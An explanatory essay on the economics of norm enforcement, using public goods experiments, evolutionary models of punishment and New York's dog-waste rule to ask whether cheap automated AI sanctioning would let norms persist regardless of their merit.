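# Cheap Automated Sanctioning by AI and the Stability of Arbitrary Norms

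## What norms and sanctions are, and why people under-enforce

A norm is a rule of behavior that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or punish those who break it. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, from a rebuke or refused help to a fine or exclusion. Sanctions help keep norms in force, but the person who imposes one bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit, so people enforce even popular norms inconsistently. AI systems that can watch, judge and penalize at little expense might remove that limit. Norms might then become harder to change, and their survival might depend less on how well they serve people.

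New York City's rule on dog waste illustrates the limit. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 1310* requires anyone in charge of a dog in a large city to remove its feces from the sidewalk or street, with a fine of up to $250 for failing to do so. The rule dates from 1978. In 2025 the Department of Sanitation wrote two tickets under it citywide, according to World Journal's *紐約滿街狗糞民怨激升 執法卻很無力*, a Chinese-language account of the department's testimony at a budget hearing. Officers once waited for three days in Mott Haven, in the Bronx, and wrote a single ticket. Week-long patrols in several neighborhoods produced none. A deputy commissioner explained in CBS News' *NYC sees spike in dog waste complaints after January's snowstorm* that an officer has to see the offense, and that owners do pick up when a uniformed agent is present.

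Residents seem to want the rule kept. Samuel, in *City Council passes bill sponsored by Council Member Justin Sanchez*, reported 2,926 complaints to the city by August 2026, nearly 400 more than in all of 2025. A complaint takes a minute and leaves city employees to watch for violators and argue with them. More fines might not be the only way to improve compliance. The Manhattan Borough President (2026) reported that blocks with few or no public litter baskets had complaint rates nearly three times those of well-served blocks, though such blocks may differ in other ways that explain this.

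### Stability, merit and arbitrariness

A norm is stable if nobody gains by breaking it alone, given how others behave and sanction. Suppose that breaking the rule saves a person *b*, that the sanction costs the violator *s*, and that the probability of detection and sanction for a given violation is *p*. That probability is the norm's coverage. For someone who cares about nothing except the sanction, the norm is stable when

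*p* × *s* ≥ *b*.

In New York the left-hand side is tiny. There were two tickets and roughly 2,500 complaints in 2025, so *p* was below one in a thousand even if there were no more violations than complaints. With a $250 fine, the expected fine per violation was about 20 cents. Owners who clean up after their dogs must therefore have other reasons, such as habit, conscience, or the look a neighbor might give, which is also a sanction. *No Evidence for Moral Reward and Punishment in an Anonymous Context* distinguishes formal punishment, which an institution carries out, from informal punishment, which individuals carry out on their own initiative.

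The merit of a norm is how well it serves the people who live under it, compared with the alternatives open to them. The dog rule has obvious merit. A norm is arbitrary if its persistence does not depend on its merit. For example, the residents of a street might shun anyone who paints a front door any color but green. Nobody gains by repainting alone, so the norm is stable, and it would be just as stable if the color were brown. This norm is harmless, but a norm of shunning anyone who called a doctor could be equally stable, and people would die as a result. A useful norm is also arbitrary if the same sanctions would keep it going after it stopped being useful.

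### The public goods game

Economists study the tension between private and shared benefit with the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with four players, each of whom receives 20 tokens. The players decide simultaneously how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total contribution by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so that every token in the project returns 0.4 to each player, including those who gave nothing:

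income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contribution

The economics textbook CORE Econ has a classroom version with the same numbers. If all four players give everything, the total is 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the total is 60 and each player gets 24 back. The three contributors end up with 24 each, while the free rider, who also kept the original 20, has 44.

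Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 on each token given to the project, because the token costs 1 and returns 0.4. Giving nothing is therefore always the best choice for a player who wants only money. For the group, however, the same token produces 1.6. If all four players follow their own interest, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they could have had. Keeping a sidewalk clean has much the same structure, because picking up after a dog takes the owner a little effort and mostly benefits other people.

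### Why punishing is a public good too

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had given and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's first-stage income by ten percent. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 for three, 9 for five, and 30 for ten.

Three punishment points would reduce the income of the free rider with 44 tokens to 30.8. He would have earned 32 by contributing, so three points are enough to make free riding unprofitable. They cost whoever assigns them 4 tokens. In one version of the experiment, the groups changed at random every round. If the free rider then started contributing his 20 tokens, each of his new partners would gain 8, and the punisher would be 4 tokens poorer. In another version, the same four people stayed together. The punisher would then gain 8 tokens in each later round, but so would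 the two contributors who hadn't paid to punish, so each of the three does best if one of the others punishes.

Punishment is thus itself a public good. Someone who follows the norm but leaves the burden of punishing violators to others is a second-order free rider. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish usually do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until so few punishers remain that ordinary free riders can return.

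How much second-order free riding weakens enforcement depends on who interacts with whom and on what punishment costs the punisher. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated populations in which some cooperators punish defectors and others, the second-order free riders, do not. When everyone interacted with a representative sample of the population, defectors won despite punishment. When individuals interacted only with their neighbors on a grid, punishers could eliminate both defectors and second-order free riders, provided the fine was large enough relative to the cost of imposing it. When that ratio was low and the benefits of cooperation were modest, defectors took over the grid too. Cheap sanctioning would raise this ratio.

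Human players also do better than pure self-interest predicts. If all players are selfish and know it, nobody punishes in the last round, because there is nothing left to gain, and by backward reasoning nobody punishes or contributes in any earlier round either. Fehr and Gächter's 112 students punished anyway, and they punished a player more heavily the further his contribution fell below the others' average. In the groups that changed every round, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without the punishment stage and 11.5 with it. In the groups that stayed together, it was 7.5 without punishment and 17.0 with it, and by the last round with punishment 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens. These results show that people can resist the pressure toward second-order free riding. Their willingness to punish doesn't prove good judgment, though, since subjects in other experiments have paid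 to enforce norms that hurt their own group.

### What enforcement costs a person

Students in the laboratory will pay to punish strangers, but New Yorkers do not punish one another enough to keep their sidewalks clean. Part of the reason is that the laboratory removed most of what discourages people from punishing. The computer showed every player exactly what each of the others had given, so detection was effortless and certain, and no player learned who had punished him. The only deterrent left was the price of the punishment points, which may be one of the smaller deterrents outside the laboratory.

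Enforcing a norm first takes attention. Somebody has to be watching when the dog squats, and the three days in Mott Haven give an idea of how much watching one ticket can require. It then takes time to judge the case and act on it, because the enforcer has to stop, establish whose dog it was, speak up and perhaps defend the accusation later.

An accuser may also pick the wrong person, or pick the right one and botch the procedure. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*, found that hearing officers had thrown out roughly 46,000 of the 98,000 civil tickets that New York police wrote in a year for offenses such as public urination. Most of the dismissals were for defects in the ticket or its delivery, which city officials blamed on police still writing every civil ticket by hand. Few of the dismissals show that the person was innocent, but the city still paid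 for an officer and a hearing without getting a sanction.

Fear of retaliation may deter private citizens most. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) ran a field experiment on how bystanders treat people who break norms in daily life. Bystanders did not punish severe violations more than mild ones, although evolutionary models of cooperation commonly assume that punishment increases with severity. But bystanders did worry more about counter-punishment when the violation was severe. A severe public violation gives them reason to think the violator is dangerous, so confronting the violator is riskier in the cases where a sanction would do the most good.

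### How groups get enforcement done anyway

One remedy is to pool the money for punishment. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) tested an arrangement in which followers could pay to support a leader, who used the fund to punish whomever he chose. Pooling is especially practical when the group also wants to punish members who cooperate but don't help with punishment. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, a single tax covered this extra punishment, whereas peers typically had to pay for each additional person they punished. But as *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* points out, paying into a voluntary pool presents much the same dilemma as contributing to the public good. Compulsory taxes remove the choice but require someone to collect them.

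Police and courts are the pooled fund on a large scale. Officers draw a salary, so no neighbor has to volunteer. But their attention is still scarce, which affects who gets sanctioned. The sanitation department wrote almost no tickets to dog owners, but in early 2026 it issued nearly 9,000 summonses to property owners for dirty sidewalks, some of them because of dog waste, World Journal reported. Property owners are easier to sanction because they can be found through the building's address, whereas a dog owner walks away.

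Punishing people through their reputation costs less money. A neighbor who has heard what you do on your morning walk can stop lending you his ladder. This works only if people know who did it and pass the news on accurately, which is more likely in a village than on a Brooklyn avenue. The neighbor who withholds help may also lose a useful acquaintance. Balafoutas and colleagues measured withheld help as one of two kinds of punishment, and it rose with the severity of the violation no more than confrontation did.

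The last remedy is to punish people who fail to punish violators. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who model cultural evolution, showed that in theory this can sustain almost any behavior. In practice it requires more monitoring, because people have to notice both a violation and a neighbor's failure to punish it.

### Price, consistency and coverage

An automated sanctioner is an AI system that detects violations and imposes sanctions without a person deciding each case. It could relieve people of the burden of enforcement by shifting it to whoever runs the system, such as a landlord, a company or a city, or by nearly eliminating it. Either way, residents would no longer have to choose between confronting a violator and leaving the job to others, and second-order free riding would matter much less. If the burden shifts, whoever takes it on gains a say in which norms get enforced. If it nearly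 vanishes, it no longer deters anyone from enforcing a norm, even one that hardly anybody cares about. It is unclear whether the norms that last under such a system would still tend to be the ones that serve people well.

The answer depends on what "costless" means, because the word conflates three properties: the burden that one more sanction places on the sanctioner, consistency (whether like cases are treated alike), and coverage (as above, the probability that a given violation is detected and sanctioned).

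Human enforcement can fall short on any of them separately. On coverage, *Illegal Dumping in Los Angeles Surges, but Just 81 Fines Issued* (Song, 2026) compares the 81 fines with more than 383,000 cleanup requests in a year, or about one fine for every 4,700 requests. On consistency, *South Bronx, East New York lead NYC in littering and panhandling tickets* (Feuerherd and Chen, 2026) reports that officers in one of New York's 78 police precincts had written more than 60 percent of the city's criminal summonses for loitering since the start of 2025. Loitering may be more common there, but hardly by enough to explain that share.

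Improving one property of enforcement doesn't necessarily improve the others. Making tickets cheaper to issue would do little for New York's dog rule, because the main difficulty is being present at the offense. A camera on a single corner could treat every passing owner alike, at almost no cost per case, but it would miss everything on the next block. Some apartment complexes in Montana instead use DNA testing, which involves no AI. KTVQ's *More Montana apartments, HOAs adopt fecal testing* describes how owners pay to register their dogs' DNA, a company tests whatever waste its staff find, and a match brings a fine, usually of a few hundred dollars. Coverage can be wide because nobody has to witness the offense, but the registration and laboratory work still cost money.

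The Montana residents who objected were thinking more about how consistent enforcement was than about how easy it was. One said a friend had gotten into trouble because the dog wandered off while the children weren't paying attention. The resident remembered a time when a neighbor would have mentioned it and accepted an apology. Some apparent under-enforcement is leniency of this kind, and making sanctions easier to impose, but no more consistent, could leave that leniency intact.

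## Why punishment can stabilize almost any behavior, and what changes when it costs nothing

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson tried to explain why people cooperate in groups too large for reciprocity. Henrich and Boyd, in *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), put the limit for models based on reciprocity at around ten members, unless the members are close relatives. Someone in a pair can answer cheating by no longer cooperating, but in a group of a hundred, this hurts ninety-eight innocent people along with the cheat. Boyd and Richerson therefore let people penalize the offender alone. This made cooperation possible in large groups, along with any other behavior that members might punish one another for not adopting.

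### The moralistic strategy

In Boyd and Richerson's model, a group drawn at random from a large population interacts repeatedly. In each round, every member first follows or breaks the norm, and can then pay to reduce the income of anyone he chooses. Following the norm costs him something and may produce a benefit that the whole group shares. People who mean to comply occasionally fail by mistake, so there is usually someone to punish eventually. Strategies that earn more gradually spread.

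The outcome depends on whom people punish. If they punish violators but not second-order free riders, punishers can persist as long as each gains more from others' compliance than he loses by punishing. Even so, as Henrich and Boyd point out, punishment can't become more than modestly common, because everyone would rather let someone else do it. The norm's merit still matters here, at least its merit for the punisher. If punishers lost less by punishing, they could enforce norms with smaller benefits, but a self-interested punisher would still have no reason to enforce a norm that brings him nothing or harms him.

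Under the moralistic strategy, a norm's stability no longer depends on its merit. A moralist follows the norm, punishes anyone who breaks it, and punishes anyone who fails to punish. Consider a group of ten moralists, with invented numbers. Following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 1 per round. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2 and the target's by 0.5. A member who breaks the norm saves 1, but the nine others punish him and he loses 4.5. If he follows the norm but doesn't punish someone else's violation, he saves 0.2, but the others punish him in the next round and he loses up to 4.5. As long as another round is likely, he does best to comply and to punish.

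This calculation barely depends on whether the norm helps or harms the group. If universal compliance makes each of ten members 3 better or worse off, a lone violator still receives nearly all of that benefit or harm, because the other nine produce it. His own compliance accounts for only 0.3, which is small beside a penalty of 4.5, and in a city his share would be almost nothing. Stability requires that punishment hurt enough compared with the costs of complying and punishing.

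With the same numbers, the norm cannot get started. One moralist among nine violators loses 1 by complying and 1.8 by punishing the others, a total of 2.8 every round. His punishment reduces each violator's payoff by 0.5, which is less than the 1 they each save by breaking the norm, so they keep breaking it. A group in which everyone breaks the norm and nobody punishes is therefore stable too. Boyd and Richerson showed that almost any norm can last once it is common, but their result gives no reason to expect any particular norm to become common.

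The post *punishing non punishers*, on the online forum LessWrong, includes an extreme example of this. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a country where every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day. All citizens must unite to kill anyone who skips the shocks, speaks out against the rule or fails to enforce it. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Alexander assumes the tradition is already so well established that everyone expects enforcement. Without that expectation, the first citizen to propose the rule would have found nobody to enforce it.

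### A bad custom held in place by expulsion

Boyd and Richerson credited two economists, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, with an earlier version of the result. Their 1989 paper, *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, is about groups that expel members who misbehave. It begins with a parable about a tribe whose members can fish alone for a bare living or hunt together for much more. Hunters have to share their meat with everyone, so nobody hunts. The elders decree that the tribe will expel anyone who avoids the hunt. The next day a powerful man named Uurguu stays behind. He argues, correctly, that expelling him would leave less meat for everyone else, but the tribe expels him anyway.

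Group members have no obvious reason to carry out a threat that hurts them. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, each round begins with a vote in which a single blackball excludes a member for that round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Under the strategy the paper calls Banishment, a member cooperates and blackballs anyone who has defected, blackballed someone without cause, or failed to blackball when he should have.

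In the last round everyone defects, because no punishment can follow. A larger group has no advantage when all its members defect, so the others lose nothing by excluding someone then, and their threat to do so is believable. That threat makes people comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Expelling someone in those earlier rounds does hurt the whole group. But a member who spares Uurguu gains only his own share of the extra meat, and the others then expel him too.

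Hirshleifer and Rasmusen count exile as expulsion, but also refusing to talk to someone, disbarring a lawyer, and shutting a defaulting country out of credit markets. An AI system that cut people off from a service they relied on would be imposing the same kind of sanction.

The model is then applied to a custom that hurts everyone who follows it. In each of two rounds, six players choose between the customary behavior and the desirable one. If all six follow the custom, each earns 25 for the round. If all six choose the desirable behavior, each earns 100. If the group splits, those who break with the custom earn 40 each and those who follow it earn nothing. A player whom the others expel before the second round loses 150.

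Without expulsion, everyone chooses the desirable behavior twice and earns 200. With expulsion, the players can also end up following the custom in the first round for fear of being expelled, then abandoning it in the second, when no punishment can follow. They then earn 125. A player who alone broke the custom in the first round would get 40 and then lose 150.

This result is stronger than showing that punishment can restrain selfishness. In the public goods game, a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. In the six-player game, both interests favor the same behavior, and fear of expulsion still overrides them. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that the custom might be a refusal to hire Black workers or a readiness to duel over slights. They concede that many theorists would expect the players to settle on the better outcome, which is also the simpler one, but reply that historical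 accident can leave a society with the worse one.

The argument relies on costless enforcement, which Hirshleifer and Rasmusen list among their key assumptions. Casting a blackball costs the voter nothing directly. If it carried even a small direct cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, nobody would punish in the last round, and the threats would then fail in every earlier round too. The arrangement would also fail if voters gained even a little directly from punishing, because members would expel people who had done nothing wrong.

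### Making do with a little conformity

Henrich and Boyd argued that punishing someone always leaves the punisher at least slightly worse off, and that any such loss brings back the second-order free rider. They were equally skeptical of Boyd and Richerson's solution, in which people punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish *them*, and so on without end. The logic was sound, but it seemed to them like a mathematical trick. They looked for an explanation that would work with a limited number of steps, even when punishers lose something by punishing.

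They found it in how people learn from one another. People in their model mostly copy whoever earns the most, but they also tend somewhat to copy the majority. The weight they give the majority is α, between 0 and 1. Conformity alone can preserve a norm that lowers its followers' earnings only if α is above one half, and in a society that conformist, no new practice could spread, however useful.

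A faint preference for doing what most people do can sustain punishment, whereas sustaining the norm without punishment would take a much stronger one. Once nearly everyone complies, the only violations are occasional mistakes, so a punisher earns just slightly less than a second-order free rider, who complies but doesn't punish. The faint preference is enough to offset that difference. Failures to punish are rarer still, because one person has to break the norm by mistake and another has to overlook it by mistake. Punishing those failures therefore hardly lowers a punisher's payoff.

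Suppose that people err with probability *e*, that a group has *N* members, and that a punishment costs the punisher φ and the target ρ. With *i* steps of punishment, the conformity needed to stabilize the last step is approximately

α ≈ (*e* × φ / ρ) × (*N* × *e*)^(*i* − 1).

In a group of 20 with an error rate of 1 percent, where a punisher loses half as much as the target, the required weight is 0.5 percent with one step, 0.1 percent with two, and 0.02 percent with three. Once punishment is stable at the last step, punishing at the step before it becomes worthwhile, because those who fail to do so are punished. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, down to following the norm itself.

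If φ is zero, the required weight is zero as well. Punishment that takes nothing from the punisher would also remove a limit on group size. When punishers do lose something by punishing, additional steps help only while *N* × *e* is less than one, which at an error rate of 1 percent means groups of fewer than 100.

The group benefit cancels out of the payoff comparison in this model too, because Henrich and Boyd give everyone an equal share of it, whether or not they comply. They also acknowledge that it is stable for everyone to violate the norm and no one to punish, and they leave competition between groups to determine which outcome spreads.

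Conformity can preserve a norm even when the sanctions are too weak to make breaking it unprofitable. If a violator can expect to lose 80 percent of what he saves by breaking the norm, Henrich and Boyd's formula implies that a conformity weight of just over one sixth is enough to sustain the norm once it is common. They suggest that this might help explain why Americans wait in line and why they pay more tax than fear of penalties would justify. It may also help explain why New York's dog owners comply when the expected fine is about 20 cents. A sanctioner might therefore maintain a norm with less coverage than would be needed if people acted only from self-interest.

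### When following the norm pays

A later model makes it easier to see how much coverage that calculation calls for. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, considered a group in which a share *x* follow the norm without punishing anyone, a share *y* follow it and punish violators, and the rest break it. Nobody punishes second-order free riders. Let *c* be the cost of following the norm. Let *p* be what a violator would lose if the whole group punished him, and *k* what a punisher would pay if the whole group consisted of violators. (The letter *p* stood for a probability in the condition for New York's dog rule. Here it is a loss.)

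Everyone shares equally in whatever the norm does for the group. Apart from that,

- a follower who does not punish loses *c*;
- a violator loses *p* × *y*;
- a punisher loses *c* + *k* × (1 − *x* − *y*).

Following the norm therefore pays when

*p* × *y* > *c*.

This is the same condition as in the dog rule, except that neighbors punish instead of sanitation officers, and the share of neighbors who punish replaces coverage.

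Punishers are worse off than other followers by *k* times the share of violators. This difference is half of *k* when half the group breaks the norm, and a fiftieth of *k* when 2 percent do. In contrast, each follower gives up *c* to follow the norm, however many others comply. Boyd and colleagues built their explanation on this asymmetry. They argue that a force too weak to sustain cooperation by itself may be strong enough to sustain punishment, which then sustains cooperation. Their force is competition between groups, while Henrich and Boyd's is conformity.

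Without such a force, second-order free riders gradually displace the punishers until *y* falls below *c*/*p*. Violating the norm then yields a higher payoff than complying, and as violations spread, the few remaining punishers each bear a greater burden.

Standard models may exaggerate the burden on punishers, because many require them to respond to every violation they see. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* lets punishers in its simulations act only some of the time, which greatly reduces their burden in large groups. The compliance condition can still hold when punishment is occasional. If *p* is four times *c* and everyone punishes every time, a violator loses four times what he saves, so the group could overlook most violations and still make compliance worthwhile.

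### Adding an automated sanctioner

Suppose an automated sanctioner joins the group. This example applies Boyd and colleagues' condition to invented numbers that are not from their paper. Following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 1, and punishment by the whole group would lower a violator's payoff by 4, so *c* = 1 and *p* = 4. With human enforcement alone, punishers have to make up more than 25 percent of the group before members do better by complying than by violating the norm.

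Let the machine detect and sanction a share *q* of violations, with a penalty of 4 each time. That share is its coverage. If its sanctions add to the ones people impose, compliance pays when

*p* × (*y* + *q*) > *c*.

| Automated coverage (*q*) | Human punishers needed | Is universal violation stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 25% | Yes |
| 10% | more than 15% | Yes |
| 20% | more than 5% | Yes |
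| 30% | none | No |

Modest automated coverage can sustain a norm as fewer people enforce it. If only 20 percent of the group still punish violators, a violator loses 0.8 but saves 1, so the norm declines. Automated coverage of 10 percent raises the loss to 1.2, which is enough to keep the norm going. The effect is slightly smaller if a violator can be penalized only once for the same act, because people then have to catch just under 17 percent of violations themselves, rather than 15.

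With human enforcement, universal compliance and universal violation can both be stable, and the group's history determines which one it has. Once machine coverage exceeds 25 percent, only universal compliance is stable. At 30 percent coverage, for example, a violator loses 1.2 on average even if no person punishes him. Violators then do worse than compliers even when everyone else breaks the norm, so the group moves toward compliance wherever it started. Whoever sets the machine's coverage and penalty can therefore determine the outcome, whatever the group's history.

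The same reasoning holds if the norm harms the group. Suppose each member loses 1 by complying and another 3 from the damage that universal compliance does, for a total of 4. If everyone broke the norm and accepted the sanctions, each would lose only 1.2. But a person who breaks it while the rest of a large group complies still suffers the damage, and he loses 1.2 to sanctions instead of the 1 he would lose by complying. So everyone complies and loses 4. In the public goods game, too, the collectively worse choice is better for the individual, but here the sanctions make it so.

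The threshold of 25 percent depends on the penalty. Coverage would have to exceed 50 percent if the penalty were 2, but only 5 percent if it were 20. People also differ in how much they lose by complying, and someone who loses 2 would go on breaking the norm at 30 percent coverage. Wrongful sanctions would also weaken the incentive to comply. If the machine penalized 5 percent of the people who complied, complying would reduce a person's expected penalty by 4 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 1, just enough to offset a loss of 1 from complying.

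### What a lower price buys

The punisher's cost, *k*, does not appear in the compliance condition, because someone thinking of breaking a norm considers how likely a sanction is and how much it would hurt, not how hard it is to impose. A lower *k* strengthens a norm only if it leads someone to catch more violations or punish them more heavily.

Suppose a New York dog owner would pay $2 to avoid picking up after his dog. With a fine of $250, the city would have to catch one violation in 125 before the fine alone changed his mind, which is more than eight times its rate in 2025.

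Everyone in these models can see who broke the norm, so *k* covers only the act of punishing. Outside the models, someone has to find out who broke it. Suppose a norm applies to 1,000 acts a day and an enforcer checks 300 of them, which gives coverage of 30 percent. Each check costs 0.05 and each sanction costs 1.

When the norm is new and everyone breaks it, the enforcer spends 15 on checks and 300 on sanctions. Once only 1 percent of acts break it, he still spends 15 on checks but only about 3 on sanctions. Free sanctions would therefore eliminate nearly all of his spending at first, but little of it later. For an established norm, an AI system helps him far more by making checks less expensive than by doing the same for sanctions.

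The savings at the beginning may have more influence on which norms exist. Someone introducing a norm faces the highest punishment costs when he has the fewest allies. If a tenth of the group punish and everyone else breaks the norm, each punisher loses 90 percent of *k* and still fails to make compliance worthwhile. He needs to recruit many more people to a cause that makes its supporters poorer. An automated sanctioner with enough coverage could establish a norm that hardly anybody held before, without this recruiting.

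Henrich and Boyd's objection to costless punishment has less force against automated sanctioning. Even a tiny cost threatens punishment among humans, because it leaves punishers slightly poorer than neighbors who don't punish, and other people imitate those neighbors. A machine doesn't stop punishing when it sees bystanders doing better, and it can continue as long as its operator can afford to pay for it. Henrich and Boyd complained that scholars who leave punishment to the state move its costs outside the problem. That is a fair criticism of an explanation for how human cooperation evolved, but moving the costs may be all that someone needs to enforce a norm today. Automated sanctioning can escape second-order free riding even if it isn't free, as long as one willing sponsor can afford it.

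### Where the motive comes from

But the sponsor has to want the norm enforced, and a low price doesn't give him a reason to want that. If *k* is zero, punishers earn exactly what other followers earn, so the payoffs no longer make punishment less common, but they don't make it more common either.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen faced this difficulty in their model. In the last round, players neither gain nor lose by expelling a defector, so a group that always defects and never expels anyone is also stable. Their remedy is to add "a little morality", a small pleasure in blackballing someone who deserves it. Players then strictly prefer to expel defectors in the last round, the threat carries back through all the earlier rounds, and Banishment becomes the only equilibrium. They distinguish this motive from altruism because it is a desire for wrongdoers to be worse off. Altruists might undermine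 cooperation by refusing to punish.

The same small motive would also sustain a bad custom. In the six-player game, suppose every player takes a slight pleasure in expelling anyone who broke the custom. Even if all the others break it with him, a player who breaks the custom in the first round earns 100 and is then sure to lose 150 in the second. If he alone kept to it, he would earn nothing in the first round and 100 in the second. The outcome worth 200 to each player is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the custom is the only one left. Morality in this narrow sense means punishing people who break whatever rule the punisher has learned, so it can eliminate the good outcome as easily as the bad one.

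An AI system's disposition to sanction has to come from its training or its operator's instructions. Going by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's result, a small but reliable disposition would be enough, and a designer could attach it to a useful, pointless or harmful rule. An operator who keeps the fines might also have a financial motive to sanction people, including innocent ones, much as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's players expel blameless members when expulsion brings a direct gain.

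People could still detect the violations. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe a manager who has trouble monitoring a team of workers, so he requires everyone to report shirkers to him and carries out the punishments himself. Reporting is only a small burden on a worker, and under the rules of Banishment a worker who fails to report is also in breach. An automated sanctioner could replace the manager, receiving the reports and penalizing both shirkers and anyone who fails to report them. The workers would then behave like moralists, whether or not any of them cared about the norm.

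## The case that cheap AI sanctioning would detach norms from their merit

A village of moralists can sustain a harmful norm without AI. To show that AI would make things worse, one has to identify something that now makes norms depend on their merit and explain why automated sanctioning would weaken it. The following argument tries to do both.

1. Enforcing a norm costs people something, so they do it selectively. A norm that few still believe in runs out of enforcers. The cost of enforcement therefore works as a continuing vote on which norms survive.
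2. An automated sanctioner does not tire, fear retaliation or lose conviction. Once it does the enforcing, people can no longer end a norm by ceasing to enforce it.
3. People often discover that an alternative works because somebody tries it and gets away with it. Wide coverage removes most of these small violations.
4. A system that learns what is normal from behavior it has itself enforced will treat compliance as approval. It will go on enforcing a norm after people have stopped approving of it.

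Conclusion: norms that AI enforces cheaply and widely would last whether or not they serve people well.

This argument is reconstructed from several writers, none of whom defends all four premises. The lawyer Steven Foster makes much of the case in *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an opinion essay in Anchoring Truths about using AI to enforce every law to the letter. He argues that human discretion softens bad laws and that people have often advanced justice from the edge of what the law permits, which supports the first and third premises. But he is defending discretion, and he thinks there is a reason "beyond mere cost" for not posting police on every corner. He doesn't go as far as to say that cost itself acts as a vote.

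The second premise has more developed support. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organization Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could replace the human supporters whose defection has brought down past regimes. The fourth premise adapts research on AI systems that learn from opinions they have helped to form. People in that research change their minds because they trust the AI, but the premise is about people who comply because they fear a sanction.

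### Enforcement cost as a vote

If the residents of a street shun anyone whose front door isn't green, they lose that neighbor's company and the use of his ladder, so they will do it only if they care about the rule. As they stop caring, they start inviting the owners of brown doors again, and the rule lapses without anyone repealing it. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) models groups that rely entirely on such voluntary punishment, and points out that what actually counts as a rule can easily differ from what a group has announced.

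In the earlier example based on Boyd and colleagues' condition, punishers had to make up more than 25 percent of the group. If only half of the people who believe in the norm care enough to punish violations, the norm survives only if more than half of the group believes in it. If punishing became so easy that every believer was willing to do it, just over a quarter would be enough. Easier enforcement thus lets a norm survive on less support, even when people do all the enforcing.

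Automated coverage also lowers the support a norm needs. If half of the believers punish violations, a machine that catches 10 percent of violations lowers the required support from 50 percent to 30 percent, and with coverage above 25 percent the norm needs no support.

So because enforcing a norm takes effort and risk, people cast a kind of vote when they choose whether to enforce it. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that this vote tracks the norm's merit. New Yorkers who complain about dog waste but never confront an owner don't want the rule gone. People who are strong or well connected risk less by confronting a violator, so their preferences count for more. In Scott Alexander's country of electric shocks, people all enforce a rule they hate.

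Sincere enforcers can be wrong as well. Dueling and the refusal to hire Black workers both had plenty of supporters who meant it.

A defender of the argument can still make the weaker claim that people may lose faith in a harmful norm somewhat sooner than in a useful one. The burden of enforcement would then remove harmful norms somewhat faster, and even a small difference could matter over several generations. This is an empirical claim, and experiments that vary the price of punishment are somewhat relevant to it. Even if it is true, the same burden also removes useful norms whose benefits are spread so thinly that nobody bothers to defend them, and the argument works only if the first effect is larger than the second.

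### Who votes once a machine enforces

Suppose the street's housing association installs a camera system that fines residents $50 a month for having a brown door. The system will keep fining them after the last resident who cared about green doors has moved away. The second premise is hard to dispute as a description of machines, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that AI systems already sanction their human users.

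Automated sanctioning passes the vote on whether to enforce a norm to the operator, who pays for the cameras and can switch them off. *A theory of appropriateness* imagines a government that wants a politer population and orders every chatbot to sanction rude users. The government would have to convince or compel only a few companies, without persuading anyone that rudeness deserves a rebuke.

When sanctioning is transferred to AI, people lose the power to refuse to punish in a single case. Foster observes that a prosecutor can decline to bring charges, a judge can dismiss them, a jury can acquit and an executive can pardon. Each can spare someone from a bad law without getting it repealed. The neighbor who keeps lending his ladder to the man with the brown door has the same power. Once the camera sends the charges, he can spare the man only by persuading the association to change the rule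 for everybody.

Foster also considers how full enforcement might improve the law. If cameras fined every driver who went one mile per hour over the limit, the outcry would push politicians to raise it. At present, drivers go three to seven miles per hour over and don't press for a change. Partial enforcement can therefore keep a bad rule in place by making it bearable, which is nearly the opposite of the first premise.

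But speeding is a special case, because nearly everybody does it and the officials who set the limit need votes. On the green street, perhaps five households in a hundred want another color, and the other 95 never receive a charge. Full enforcement provokes much less outcry when a rule burdens only a few people than when most people break it. And if the operator is a landlord or a company, nobody can vote it out.

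### How people learn that an alternative works

Someone has to try a practice that works before other people can copy it. A resident who paints her door brown without being punished shows her neighbors that brown looks fine and that nobody minds much.

Suppose 20 households in a town try a forbidden practice. If sanctions reach 5 percent of violators, about 19 households escape them. At 95 percent, about one does, and most of the 20 would have foreseen this and never tried. Those who try anyway may make the practice look worse than it is. If it makes a household better off by 3 but the penalty is 4, the household ends up worse off than its neighbors, and people who imitate success will avoid a practice that would have benefited them without the penalty.

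However, people can often distinguish the results of an act from the punishment for it. A driver's friends can see that he arrived safely even though he got a ticket. Foster's own example of progress at the edge of what is permitted is the struggle over civil rights, in which protesters openly broke segregation laws and went to jail. The arrests drew attention to the cause. Sanctions didn't prevent discovery there because the protesters were willing to bear them and the public could see what the protesters were being punished for.

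Small violations also reveal little about alternatives that work only if everyone adopts them. A driver who switches to the left side of the road on her own will not learn whether her country would be better off if everyone did.

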